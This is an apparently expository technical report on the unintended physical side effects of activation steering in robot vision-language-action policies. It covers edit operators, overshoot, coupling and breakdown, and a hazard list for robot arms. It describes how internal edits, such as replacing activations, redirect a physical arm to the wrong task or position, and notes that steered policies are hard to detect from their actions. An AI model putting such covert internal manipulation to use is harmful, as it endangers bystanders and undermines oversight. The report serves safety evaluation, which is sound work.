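# Unintended physical side effects of activation steering in robot policies

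## How activation steering acts on a robot policy

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a trained neural network by editing its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, while the network runs. It doesn't change the weights. Researchers developed the technique on language models, where an edit can shift the sentiment or topic of a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) applied it to robots by fixing the activity of neurons associated with words such as "fast", which changed the movements of a simulated arm and a real one. The network in these experiments was a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images, an instruction and often the robot's own state into robot actions. A VLA serves as the robot's policy, the rule that determines its next action from its sensor readings.

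Steering doesn't require retraining the policy, and it sometimes works where a reworded instruction does not. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to pick up a mug full of coffee. The unedited policy gripped the handle in 14% of attempts and otherwise gripped the rim, with one finger in the coffee. Rewording the instruction raised the rate of handle grips to 46%, and steering raised it to 74%.

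A side effect is any change in the robot's behaviour that steering causes and the user did not ask for. Unlike the worse text that a side effect produces in a language model, an unintended motion may make the robot hit a shelf or a person.

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of 130 tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Steering studies mostly use four of its suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), which have ten tasks each. Several groups have also tried their edits on DROID, a standardised platform for real robot arms with a large dataset of demonstrations.

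### From camera image to motion

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, is a simple example of how a control step works. At each step it receives only the current camera image and a written instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). Two vision encoders divide the image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers. A projector converts these lists into the format that the language model Llama 2 uses for words, so that patches and words form one sequence. The sequence then passes through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer first moves information between positions in the sequence (attention) and then processes each position separately (the feed-forward part).

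The last layer yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. In an ordinary language model, tokens are pieces of words. *OpenVLA* (2024) reassigns the 256 least-used tokens so that each stands for one of 256 equal intervals, or bins, in the range of a motion command. At each step the model outputs seven of these tokens, which together specify a small change in the gripper's position and orientation and whether the gripper opens or closes. The arm carries out the command, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

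Many newer VLAs generate motion differently. Emitting a long string of action tokens through a model of this size is slow, which *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, lists among the costs of the token approach. The alternative is an action expert, a separate part of the network that generates motion from what the vision-language part has computed. The reference design is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, for which Black, Brown and colleagues, in *π0* (2024), give the details. Its inputs are two or three images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. The vision-language part, with three billion parameters, processes the images and the instruction once. The action expert, a tenth of that size, starts from random noise in the shape of 50 future actions and refines it in ten passes:

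A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · F(A(τ), o)

Here A is the block of 50 actions, o is the sensor data and instruction the model has received, and F is the correction the action expert computes. τ runs from 0, where A is pure noise, to 1, where A is ready to use. The whole process takes 73 milliseconds.

An action chunk is a block of several future actions. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) that nearly every large robot policy since 2023 predicts actions in chunks. The robot executes all or part of a chunk without using a new image. With π0, arms that run at 20 commands a second execute 16 actions over 0.8 seconds, and robots that run at 50 commands a second execute 25 actions over 0.5 seconds.

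A policy's design determines how an edit reaches the motors. In OpenVLA, the edited network itself scores the action tokens. In π0, an edit to the vision-language part affects motion only through the action expert, which draws on that part at every refinement pass. An edit made directly to the action expert acts again at each pass, as in the algorithm of *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026). Some versions mix features of the two designs. A later version of OpenVLA outputs continuous numbers without a separate action expert, and a variant of π0 outputs tokens.

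With tokens, every command has to fall into some bin, so a slight disturbance inside the network can shift a command into the wrong one. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced OpenVLA's activations with close reconstructions of them, and the task success rate (the share of rollouts, or complete attempts, that reach the task's goal) fell to zero at every layer except the last. Chunks delay the policy's response to new images. An arm that moves at 15 centimetres a second, a typical average for unsteered OpenVLA in LIBERO, covers 12 centimetres in 0.8 seconds. If an edit has redirected the chunk towards an obstacle, the policy does not respond to a new image until the arm has travelled that distance.

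### The residual stream and the simplest edit

For each position in the sequence, the transformer carries a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. In π0 this vector has 2,048 numbers in the vision-language part and 1,024 in the action expert, and it passes through 18 layers.

Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such vectors. If the network represents "high" in this way, adding a fixed vector v to the residual stream makes the representation more "high", and subtracting it makes it less so. Häon and colleagues take this assumption from research on language models, where it is called the linear representation hypothesis. For robots, there is now decent evidence for at least half of it, namely that quantities can be read linearly from the activations. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted observers, small linear models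 that estimate a quantity from the activations, to four VLAs. The observers recovered the gripper's position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit, but were markedly less accurate for the movement the policy was about to command.

Reading a quantity is weaker than controlling it. (A thermometer tells the temperature of a room, but pushing its needle does not heat the room.) To test control one has to make the edit, and the simplest one is addition:

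h′ = h + αv

where h is the residual stream at some layer, v is the direction of the concept and α is the steering strength. Buurmeijer and colleagues applied this edit at one layer at a time, in 50 LIBERO episodes, with v taken from their observers. Larger values of α generally produced larger average changes in the commanded vertical movement, both in π0 and in its token-emitting variant. The gripper's open-or-close command responded less regularly. Edits to later layers did less, perhaps because the activations there are larger and a fixed addition is small beside them.

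A toy example with three numbers shows the effect of the addition. Let h = (1, 0, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 2. Then h′ = h + αv = (2.2, 1.6, 2). Suppose that the later layers compute the upward movement, in centimetres, as the first number plus half the second, and the gripper's closing command as the third number minus half the second. The upward movement increases from 1 to 3, as the user wanted, but the closing command also drops unintentionally from 2 to 1.2. At α = 5, the arm rises by 6 centimetres and the closing command is 0, so the gripper no longer holds anything.

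If a later computation takes the dot product of the stream with a vector w, adding αv to the stream changes the result by α(w · v). The result stays the same only when w is orthogonal to v, and the way v is chosen does not guarantee this for the computations that control the gripper, the speed or the choice of object. Networks are not linear, so this rule is an approximation that gets worse as α grows.

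Steering towards "fast" is also difficult because speed, unlike height, is a change over time, and a policy that receives one image and no history cannot work out how fast its arm is moving. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* that a direction may correlate with speed without giving direct control of it. An edit towards "fast" can make the next movement larger, as Häon and colleagues found in simulation, but nothing inside a policy like OpenVLA tracks whether the arm is already moving fast enough.

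To test how much of a robot's motion depends on the residual stream, Grant and colleagues recorded the stream in the action expert of π0.5, a successor of π0, during one task. They then overwrote the stream with this recording while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. Over 1,968 episodes, the simulated arm followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In two other VLAs the figure was between 50 and 60%, so the result depends on the architecture. They repeated the experiment on a physical arm after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 rollouts the gripper closed at the old position, on the wrong block if one was there and on nothing otherwise. Overwriting the stream is a much cruder intervention than adding αv, and the size of the effect does not carry over to ordinary steering. But the experiment shows that editing activations alone can send a physical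 arm to the wrong place even when the camera shows where the object is.

### Why an error in a robot differs from an error in text

A robot policy's outputs affect its later inputs, as a language model's do. The important differences between them are how errors grow and whether errors can be undone.

The classic result on how errors accumulate concerns policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, as VLAs do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher encountered. An error leads to a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where further errors are more likely. The expected number of errors in T steps can therefore reach T²ε, compared with Tε if errors did not affect later steps. For a 100-step task with ε = 0.001, that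 is up to 10 errors compared with 0.1.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that an imitation-learned policy's final error can grow exponentially with task length when actions are continuous, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. For discrete choices such as words, the growth is at most polynomial. Their proof covers smooth, deterministic policies. In their simulations, policies that generate actions from noise did better, and action chunks improved results further, so a design like π0 has some protection. In a steered robot, chunks reduce compounding errors but delay the response to unexpected contact.

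None of these theorems is about steering, so applying them to it is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because a fixed edit pushes in the same direction at every step, whereas random errors partly cancel. OpenVLA commands changes of position, so the pushes add up. An extra 2 millimetres upwards per step comes to 6 centimetres after 30 steps, or five seconds. The policy may correct some of this, since each new image shows the raised arm and training may have taught it to come down from there, but how much it corrects has to be measured.

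Robot policies also act through physical contact, which can have irreversible effects. A user can delete a bad paragraph of text and ask for another, but no later edit helps once a robot has dropped a mug. Buurmeijer and colleagues note that later interventions also can't change a choice the robot has already carried out, such as which object to grasp.

### Overshoot, coupling and breakdown

Suppose an operator wants a robot arm to carry a mug under a shelf and well clear of the clutter on the table below, so they steer it towards "high". The steering could lift the mug into the shelf.

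Overshoot is a side effect in which the requested change goes too far for the situation. For example, the arm may rise as requested but drive the mug into the shelf. Babu and colleagues show a similar case in simulation, where the arm has to put a mug in a microwave. With a strong fixed edit towards "high", the arm lifts the mug too far and hits the top of the microwave.

The arm may instead clear the shelf at the right height but let the mug slip, because the edit has also weakened the grip, as in the toy case above. This is coupling, in which the edit changes a behaviour other than the requested one. One known reason to expect coupling is that single neurons are often involved in several unrelated concepts. Babu and colleagues had to inspect their candidate neurons by hand and discard the ambiguous ones before steering with the remaining ten.

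In a breakdown, the edit damages the policy so much that it no longer acts competently. The arm may grope beside the mug or stop halfway. Measurements by Babu and colleagues suggest that breakdown is not just overshoot caused by a stronger edit. When they set the selected neurons to a high fixed value to raise the arm, average task success across the four LIBERO suites fell from about 71% to 27%, and in every suite the gripper's average height was slightly lower than without steering.

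Overshoot, coupling and breakdown need different tests. Overshoot depends on the surroundings. An edit that is harmless over an open table may be dangerous under a shelf, so the tester has to vary the scene, for example by lowering the shelf step by step, and record the clearance. For coupling, the scene can stay the same, but the tester has to record behaviour the edit was not meant to change, such as grip, tilt, speed and choice of object, and compare it with rollouts of the unsteered policy. Breakdown shows up on an empty table, as a fall in task success as steering strength increases.

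Any of these could cause a dropped mug. An easy first test is to repeat the rollout with the shelf removed. If the mug now arrives, the cause was probably overshoot. If the arm still reaches its target but loses the mug on the way, coupling is more likely. Task success alone would reveal little here, because LIBERO's built-in check only tests whether the goal was reached. A mug that scrapes along the underside of the shelf before arriving still passes.

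## Specifying what the edit changes, where and how strongly

A phrase such as "steered towards low" is too vague to identify an edit. Two groups can use it for edits that differ in layer, formula and timing within the task, and a test of one edit is then weak evidence about the other. Watching the robot doesn't show which edit is running either. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* warns that a steered policy is hard to tell from an unmodified one by its actions alone, and recommends logging the edit as part of the policy's specification.

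Before any test, an evaluator needs a written record of the model checkpoint, the layer, the token positions, the operator (the formula that turns the old activations into the new ones), the steering strength, when the edit is active, and the method that produced the steering direction.

### Why each item matters

Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of a neuron can shift between models and tasks, so an edit towards "up" in one checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights) may do something else after retraining. This risk probably depends on which layer the edit changes. Grant and colleagues compared OpenVLA with its later version that outputs continuous numbers, and found nearly identical average activations in the first half of the network and the largest differences in the last layer.

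The choice of layer can also determine whether an edit has any effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) added randomly chosen directions of equal length at eight layers of π0.5. The gripper moved furthest when they edited the first layer of the action expert, and the effect fell sharply at deeper layers. The effect was exactly zero at the last layer of the vision-language part, probably because the action expert takes its input from inside each vision-language layer and nothing uses the output of the last one. An evaluator who tested an edit there would find no side effects at any strength.

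A software mistake can produce the same false reassurance. Programmers usually apply an edit through a hook, a small function that intercepts a layer's output. Grant and colleagues found that the code that runs SmolVLA, a small VLA, bypasses the usual place to attach a hook, so an edit there has no effect on the robot's actions. They checked their own hooks by confirming that an edit which changes nothing leaves the actions identical. A disconnected hook would also pass that check, so a second check is worth adding, using an edit so large that the actions have to change.

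The number of token positions edited determines how many copies of the edit enter the network. In π0.5, each camera image takes up 256 positions. Swann and colleagues add their vector at every position of the edited layer, whereas Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (2025), edit only the last action token. The same strength therefore produces a different intervention in each set-up.

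The strength also can't be interpreted without knowing the operator. Setting α = 0 leaves the network unchanged if the operator adds a vector, but switches neurons off if the operator fixes their activations at α. The length of the change relative to the length of the residual stream, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖, is easier to compare across operators. Grant and colleagues set the size of some of their edits as a fraction of the stream's length at each position.

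The period when the edit is active matters because a robot's task has phases, and an internal state that suits carrying may be wrong for reaching. The method that produced the direction also limits what the direction can mean. COAST derives its edit from rollouts labelled as successes or failures, and on real robots a success meant only that the drawer was open, the microwave shut or the toy in the cabinet. A rollout that knocked something over on the way could count as a success, and whatever those rollouts have in common may enter the edit.

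### Neurons chosen by their words

Häon and colleagues edit the feed-forward part of the transformer layers. Its output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here x is the input, fᵢ(x) is the activity of neuron i for that input, and wᵢ is the neuron's value vector, a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Because a value vector has the same dimension as the residual stream, the model's output layer can convert it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens serve as the neuron's label. In π0, one neuron's top tokens included "tough", "strength" and "toughness", and another's were all action tokens.

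Such labels mostly survived when the vision-language model became a robot policy, even though the policy outputs only actions. The team sampled ten neurons per layer and checked whether at least four of each neuron's top 30 tokens shared a pattern. They found patterns about as often in π0 as in the model its developers built it from.

To steer, they choose a set S of neurons with related labels and clamp them, which means holding their activity at a constant α whatever the input. The stream then changes by

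Δ = Σ (α − fᵢ(x)) wᵢ, summed over the neurons in S

The effect of a clamp depends on the neuron's original activity. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 over an open table and 12 near a shelf. Clamping it at 10 adds 9wᵢ over the table but subtracts 2wᵢ near the shelf. The clamp also removes any information the neuron carried to later layers about the difference between the two places.

The simulated experiments clamped 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA, with α from 2 to 20, and ran ten rollouts per task on LIBERO's Long suite. On average, the gripper moved 27.73% further with "fast" neurons clamped than with "slow" ones, and the largest difference was 148.54%. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so the difference was large in some settings and absent or slightly reversed in at least one. Both policies were steered, so the 27.73% doesn't measure how far either departed from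 the unsteered policy.

In a second experiment, the team clamped "up" neurons in the first half of the network, the second half or both. The mean displacements along the Y axis, which the paper does not define, were 0.007, 0.086 and 0.098 respectively, so nearly all of the effect came from the later layers.

The hardware experiments used a UR5, an industrial robot arm, with π0-FAST, the variant of π0 that outputs tokens. The arm was new to the model, so the team first fine-tuned it on their own demonstrations, which deliberately included low, medium and high lifts of a toy penguin and slow, medium and fast transport of a toy seal. The instructions didn't mention these differences. The team then clamped six neurons at α = 10 and compared the results with those from making no edit, clamping six random neurons, and adding words to the instruction. They ran ten rollouts for each condition.

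The "low" edit produced the lowest lifts and the "slow" edit the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" edits produced motion similar to the unsteered policy's, perhaps because that was already high and fast. Steering random neurons made little difference, and changing the instruction had less effect than steering. This is reasonable evidence that the word labels are related to motion, at least when the training data contain the relevant variation. It doesn't show that the same method would find a "low" edit in a policy whose demonstrations were all at one height.

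At each step of the speed test, the team computed the actions of all the variants but executed only the unsteered ones, never the "slow" or "fast" ones. They then compared the sizes of the predicted movements. This is a fair comparison of single predictions from the same situations, but it could not reveal a collision, a dropped toy or an error that builds up as the robot acts on edited commands, which is a serious limitation for safety. Only the height test ran steered actions on the physical arm.

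Häon and colleagues don't report task success for any of these experiments, in simulation or on the arm. They measure displacement and height, so a stalled arm would count as a strong "slow" result. They acknowledge the related problem that a cluster of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". Babu and colleagues later measured task success under this kind of clamp and found that it fell steeply, so reporting it here could have changed the interpretation of these results.

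The neuron lists in the paper's appendix are a good reason to record more than the name of an edit. Three of the six "slow" neurons have "safe" as their main word, because the team searched for both keywords. Two of the six "fast" neurons are mostly about "risk". The top of one "low" neuron's list alternates between "low" and "high". Nobody has tested whether the "risk" neurons make the arm's motion riskier, but an operator who selects "fast" should at least know that the edit includes them.

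A record of the "low" edit, reconstructed from the paper, would look like this:

| Item | "Low" edit on the UR5 |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | π0-FAST after 5,000 fine-tuning steps on 75 recordings of the penguin task |
| Layer | Six numbered neurons, probably one in the first layer and five in layers 15 to 17 of 18 |
| Token positions | No restriction mentioned |
| Operator | Clamp |
| Strength | α = 10 |
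| Active period | No start or stop mentioned |
| Source of the direction | Neurons whose top ten tokens most often contained "low" |

The layers are inferred from the neurons' serial numbers, assuming that the numbering runs through the network in order. The formula for the edit sets the neurons' activity to 10, although the appendix describes "upweighting" the vectors by a coefficient of 10, which suggests multiplication. For a neuron whose normal activity is 3, multiplication would give 30 instead of 10.

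### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to separate the concepts that single neurons mix. It is a small network that rewrites the residual stream h as a list of feature activations z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the stream from the list:

ĥ = Dz + b

Here D is a matrix with one column per feature, b is a constant vector and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is a direction in the residual stream, so it can serve as a steering direction. People label the features afterwards by looking at the moments when they are most active. Swann and colleagues point out on their project page that a feature is not guaranteed to correspond to one human concept.

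Khan and colleagues used this method to open a robot's gripper. Their policy was similar to Magma, a VLA built on the language model Llama 3, and its task in simulation was to put a carrot on a plate. They collected pairs of inputs that differed only in whether the gripper should open or close, computed the features for both, and averaged the differences into a vector u. During the task they encoded the stream at layer 25, added αu to the features, decoded the result and put it in place of the original stream:

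h′ = D(z + αu) + b = h + αDu + (ĥ − h)

The last term is the reconstruction error, which enters the policy even at α = 0. It may have been large here because the autoencoder came from a text-only Llama 3 and was not trained on robot data.

The edit made the policy open the gripper more. Feature 4909 accounted for much of the effect, but steering with it alone also caused weaker, persistent changes in the activity of many other features. Khan and colleagues consider these side changes the central problem of the method, and in this report's terms they are a possible internal cause of coupling. A gripper that opens more often could easily drop the carrot, but the paper reports how long the gripper stayed open and not whether the carrot reached the plate. The effect of these side changes on the arm is therefore unknown.

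Reconstruction error can ruin not only OpenVLA, with its action tokens, but also a policy with continuous actions. Grant and colleagues averaged the activations of π0.5 over the action positions before passing them through an autoencoder. The reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variance, yet task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. A safer way to write the result back is to add only the difference that the edit makes:

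h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list of features. The reconstruction error then cancels. In the continuous version of OpenVLA, averaging had reduced success from 80% to 7%, and this collapse disappeared when Grant and colleagues used the second formula.

Swann and colleagues avoid the error by using the autoencoder only to find a direction v, one column of D, and then adding αv to the stream. Their experiments on π0.5 in LIBERO provide the clearest published examples of a well-understood feature having an unwanted physical effect.

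Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. When steered with this feature in three tasks, the arm approached the right object each time but hovered above it without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object, and more strongly as it nears the destination. When steered with this feature, the arm skipped the grasp in all three tasks and went straight to the destination. In one task, which was to put a can of soup in a basket, the arm hit the basket and pushed it away.

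Swann and colleagues take these results as confirmation that they had labelled the features correctly, which seems right. But for a user who wanted steadier carrying, the skipped grasp would be coupling, and it led to a collision. The timing of the edit is probably part of the cause. The edit ran from the tenth timestep to the end, so the "carrying" feature was active before the robot held anything. An edit with the same name, layer, direction and strength might behave quite differently if it began after the grasp.

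The steered policy also didn't look broken, even at high strengths. It kept approaching objects, trying to grasp them or moving on to another part of the task. That is reassuring, but it means a person watching may not notice anything wrong until the robot has left out a step.

These were among the best features available. A classifier the team trained on 30 hand-labelled examples labelled only 32 of the 2,044 active features in the same layer as general, and the rest as memorised from particular demonstrations. It probably undercounts the general ones, since it misses features that are active only once per episode. Steering with memorised features sometimes drove the arm in one direction and sometimes apparently replayed a stored movement. Many features with clear labels had little effect or an unpredictable one, so a clear label can't replace testing the feature in a rollout. All the steering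 tests in the paper's first version were simulated. Grant and colleagues cite later work by the same team on a real DROID robot, where features changed which object the robot chose when it had no instruction.

### Gates and replacement

COAST multiplies the stream instead of adding to it:

h′ = Mh, with M = (1 − β)I + βC

I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and β is the steering strength, from 0 to 1. C is a matrix that gives more weight to directions in which activations vary a lot across successful rollouts and little across failed ones. Along each of its main directions, C multiplies the stream by a number μ between 0 and 1, and the whole gate multiplies it by 1 − β + βμ. At β = 0.5, the stream keeps 95% of its size along a direction with μ = 0.9 and 55% along one with μ = 0.1.

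The gate can therefore only shrink parts of the activation. It spares the directions that distinguish success from failure and suppresses those that both outcomes share, on the assumption that shared directions are irrelevant to the outcome. That assumption is questionable for side effects. If the policy always holds a cup upright, whether it succeeds or fails, the gate may weaken the activity that keeps the cup upright. The formulas also suggest that the gate can shrink the part of the activation that is the same in every rollout, because the fitting procedure subtracts the average activation before computing C, but the gate multiplies the whole stream. COAST cautions that β = 1 can be too aggressive. The method raised task success in its tests, but that doesn't rule out losses of this kind.

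Replacement is the operator in the experiments where Grant and colleagues overwrote the stream with a recording of another task:

hₜ ← hₜ(recorded)

where t is the timestep. There is no strength to adjust in this basic form. In their main simulated experiment they overwrote all 50 action positions at two late layers of the action expert and left the image and instruction positions alone. Everything the network had computed about the current scene at the overwritten positions was lost, which fits the result that the arm went to the recorded place. The record for such an edit has to include the source rollout and its length, because the policy resumes its normal behaviour in the middle of the task if the recording runs out.

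Grant and colleagues also define a gentler operator that multiplies the activation of one autoencoder feature by α and adds the difference to the stream. It has no effect while the feature is inactive. Applied to a "carrying" feature, it would in principle not affect the approach or the grasp, though nobody has reported testing this.

### What each operator disturbs

In the table, v is a direction in the residual stream, z is the activation of a single feature, and d is that feature's column of D.

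| Operator | New activation | Setting that changes nothing | What it disturbs besides the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (Swann and colleagues) | h + αv | α = 0 | Every later computation that responds to v |
| Clamp (Häon and colleagues) | h + Σ(α − fᵢ)wᵢ | None in general | Computations that respond to any wᵢ, and the information the neurons carried about the scene |
| Encode, add, decode (Khan and colleagues) | h + αDu + (ĥ − h) | None in general | Computations that respond to Du, and everything the autoencoder reconstructs badly |
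| Feature scaling (Grant and colleagues) | h + (α − 1)zd | α = 1 | Computations that respond to d, but only while the feature is active |
| Gate (COAST) | Mh | β = 0 | All directions that C does not favour, including ones that both outcomes need |
| Replacement (Grant and colleagues) | Recorded h | None in general | All current information at the overwritten positions |

In principle, addition and feature scaling disturb the activations least, and replacement disturbs them most. Buurmeijer and colleagues limit the disturbance from addition further by computing the smallest vector that brings a measured quantity into the desired range. But a small change to the activations can still have a large effect on motion. Swann and colleagues added a single vector, one of the least disruptive edits in the table, and the robot stopped grasping. None of these works compares collisions, drops or skipped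 steps across operators when each produces the same amount of the requested change, though evaluators would find that comparison the most useful.

An evaluator can work out from the formulas which control runs to include. With Khan and colleagues' operator, a rollout at α = 0 isolates the damage from the autoencoder. A clamp has no neutral setting, but the evaluator can hold the neurons at their average activity. This removes their information about the scene without pushing the policy in any direction on average. If the robot already drops the mug in that control run, a lower steering strength won't fix the problem.

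## Listing the physical hazards an edit can cause

Once the edit is recorded, the evaluator can work out what it might do to the objects and people around the robot. Each entry should name a motion the edit could cause and the harm that motion could do. For example, the "high" clamp might raise the arm while it is putting a mug into a microwave, so that the mug hits the top and coffee spills on the person standing there. A tester can check this by measuring the gripper's height, detecting the contact and looking for the spill, whereas an entry like "Steering towards 'high' may be unsafe" is too vague to test.

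A small edit can cause a large motion. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports that clamping a single feature of OpenVLA moved the arm 5 to 22 centimetres along the intended axis within twenty control steps, for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Twenty steps take just over three seconds at OpenVLA's usual rate, and a shelf or a bystander's hand is often less than 22 centimetres from the arm. In LIBERO's Object suite, clamping the "up" feature increased the share of steps with an upward command from 14% to 100%. The share was 13% with unrelated features clamped and 11% with a random direction clamped.

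The list below is for a robot arm that moves household objects.

| Hazard | From motion to harm | Usual kind of side effect | Evidence under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | The arm goes too high, too low or too far and hits a fixture, an object or a person | Overshoot | Simulation, as single examples |
| Dropped load | A jerk or a weaker grip releases the object, which breaks, spills or falls on someone | Coupling | Simulation, as single examples |
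| Wrong object | The gripper takes a neighbouring object, which may be sharp, hot or fragile | Coupling | A real arm, after full replacement of activations; smaller edits only when researchers intended the switch |
| Wrong place | The arm carries out a familiar motion where its target no longer is | Coupling | A real arm, after full replacement |
| Excess speed or force | A fast arm knocks things over, or an arm in contact presses too hard | Overshoot or breakdown | Speed in simulation; force only inferred |
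| Stalling | The arm stops with a load in its gripper or in someone's way | Breakdown | Simulation |

The last column covers only the step from edit to motion. Injury and property damage are inferences in every row, because the steering experiments measured neither.

A mobile robot's hazard list needs other entries, such as leaving the route or failing to stop. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, used activation steering to help robots recover in unfamiliar real-world settings. The policies they steered choose between moving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. An edit that suppressed "stop" would be an obvious danger, though that is an inference too.

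Unsteered policies also cause most of these hazards. In *RedVLA* (2026), which deliberately placed hazards in the scene, a robot told to put cream cheese in a basket picked up the knife lying on top of it. Others knocked over wine bottles while carrying a bowl. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes grippers that released objects too early or too late, and a robot that started a dish-cleaning routine when told to put a sponge in a pot. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, and the policy still reached for the spot where the bottle usually stood. A dropped mug in a steered rollout is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the drop. The evaluator has to run the unsteered policy from the same starting positions and count how much more often each hazard occurs with the edit.

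### The mug and the microwave

The clearest example of a collision comes from Babu and colleagues' microwave task, where a fixed "height" edit drove the mug into the top of the microwave. In the rollouts they show, the unsteered arm stayed low and also failed to place the mug properly. They report that lifting the mug too far led to dropped objects as well as collisions. The robot completed the task when a controller reduced the steering strength during insertion.

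The arm reaches down to the mug, grips it, lifts it, carries it across, moves it into the microwave, under the top, lets go, withdraws and shuts the door. Extra height helps while the arm carries the mug over clutter, but the edit holds the edited neurons at the same activity throughout the task.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let y be the gripper's height above the path it would have taken without steering. At each step the edit pushes the gripper up by b, and the policy, which receives a new image, corrects a fraction k of the error:

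y′ = y + b − ky

The gripper stops rising when the upward push per step, b, equals the policy's correction, ky, which happens at an extra height of y = b/k. With a push of 2 millimetres and a correction of 5% per step, the gripper settles 4 centimetres too high. Over an open table, the extra height is harmless and may be what the user wanted. If the mug has only 3 centimetres of clearance inside the microwave, the mug hits the top. If the offset is already there when the arm reaches for the mug, the fingers close too high. A real policy won't correct by the same fraction everywhere, but the room for error still changes from phase to phase, and a constant edit does not adjust for that.

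Other examples from Babu and colleagues fit this account. When the robot had to put a can of soup and a box of cream cheese in a basket, fixed height steering often prevented it from grasping the first object. The gripper's average height fell, presumably because the arm stayed near the table instead of carrying things. This may partly explain why strong steering towards "high" lowered the average height in every suite. In another example, the edit made the arm move upward abruptly and drop what it was holding. This would count as coupling, but the cause could be the jerk or a change in the grip, and the pictures aren't enough to tell which.

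*Cue the Flow* (2026), which steers policies towards a marked object, found the same weakness. Its steering strength stays constant throughout the rollout, which can disturb the policy too much when the task needs precision and cause errors such as overshooting and unstable grasps.

The most fragile phase depends on the policy. Grant and colleagues steered π0.5 in different phases and found that it was most sensitive while carrying an object. GR00T N1.5, a VLA from Nvidia, was most sensitive at the start. Removing features early in an episode lowered its success rate by about 30 percentage points, as much as removing them throughout, whereas removing them later lowered it by about 14 points. An evaluator should therefore give each phase its own entry in the hazard list.

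The microwave collision shows that the hazard is real, but not how common it is, since Babu and colleagues give examples of collisions and drops without counting them. In 20 rollouts per method on this task, the policy succeeded 10 times without steering and 10 times with fixed height steering at the strength that worked best for the task. A fixed edit therefore does not have to end in a collision if its strength suits the task. Speed was harder to steer safely, with only 4 successes in 20 rollouts even at the best fixed strength for "fast".

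### Activations from another task

A robot can collide with objects or drop them while attempting the right task, but an edit can also make it carry out a different task. Grant and colleagues showed this in experiments where they replaced the live activations during one task with activations from another. They wanted to know whether the activations in π0.5's action expert represent a task, such as picking up the cup, or a path to a particular place.

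For π0.5, the direction of the commands was closer to the recorded task than to the robot's assigned task in 99.6% of episodes. The robot completed its assigned task in only 2.6% of episodes. A stricter test, which compares the shape of the whole path and allows for differences in timing, found that 87% of paths in a subset of 338 episodes were closer to the recorded task.

In other VLAs, the result depends heavily on the scoring. The continuous version of OpenVLA scored 96.4% when Grant and colleagues left out near-ties, but 77.9% when they included them. GR00T scored 57.0% when measured by the direction of the commands and 6.7% when measured by the velocity of the gripper. The robots still failed at their tasks, but an evaluator can't assume that they went to the recorded place instead.

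For the hardware test, Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on a UR10e industrial arm with 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. The unedited policy succeeded in 160 of 210 rollouts. They then swapped activations between two of the tasks, one to put a soft toy in a bowl and the other to stack a grey block on a blue one.

| Condition | Robot told to move the toy, does the block task | Robot told to stack blocks, does the toy task |
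|---|---|---|
| Activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No edit | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction of the same length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight rollouts not counted as the toy task, the arm also reached for the toy first and turned to something else only after failing to grip the soft material. The random edit made the arm move incoherently. These controls are convincing evidence that the content of the recorded activations, not just the size of the disturbance, determined where the arm went.

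The same arm went to the object's old position in all 50 rollouts after Grant and colleagues moved the object. When two blocks were swapped, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. The unedited policy reached the moved object when given the instruction for the recorded task, so neither the camera nor the policy's training explains the error. After the recording ran out, the arm performed fragments of its trained tasks, again at their original positions.

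Grant and colleagues call this motion coordinate-bound, meaning that the activations in the action expert send the arm to a position in the workspace regardless of what is there now. They didn't shift the whole scene at once, so they acknowledge that the position might instead be relative to the rest of the scene. Either way, the hazard is that the arm moves competently towards a place where something used to be, and a knife or a hand might be there instead. The movement may look normal to a bystander until the gripper closes.

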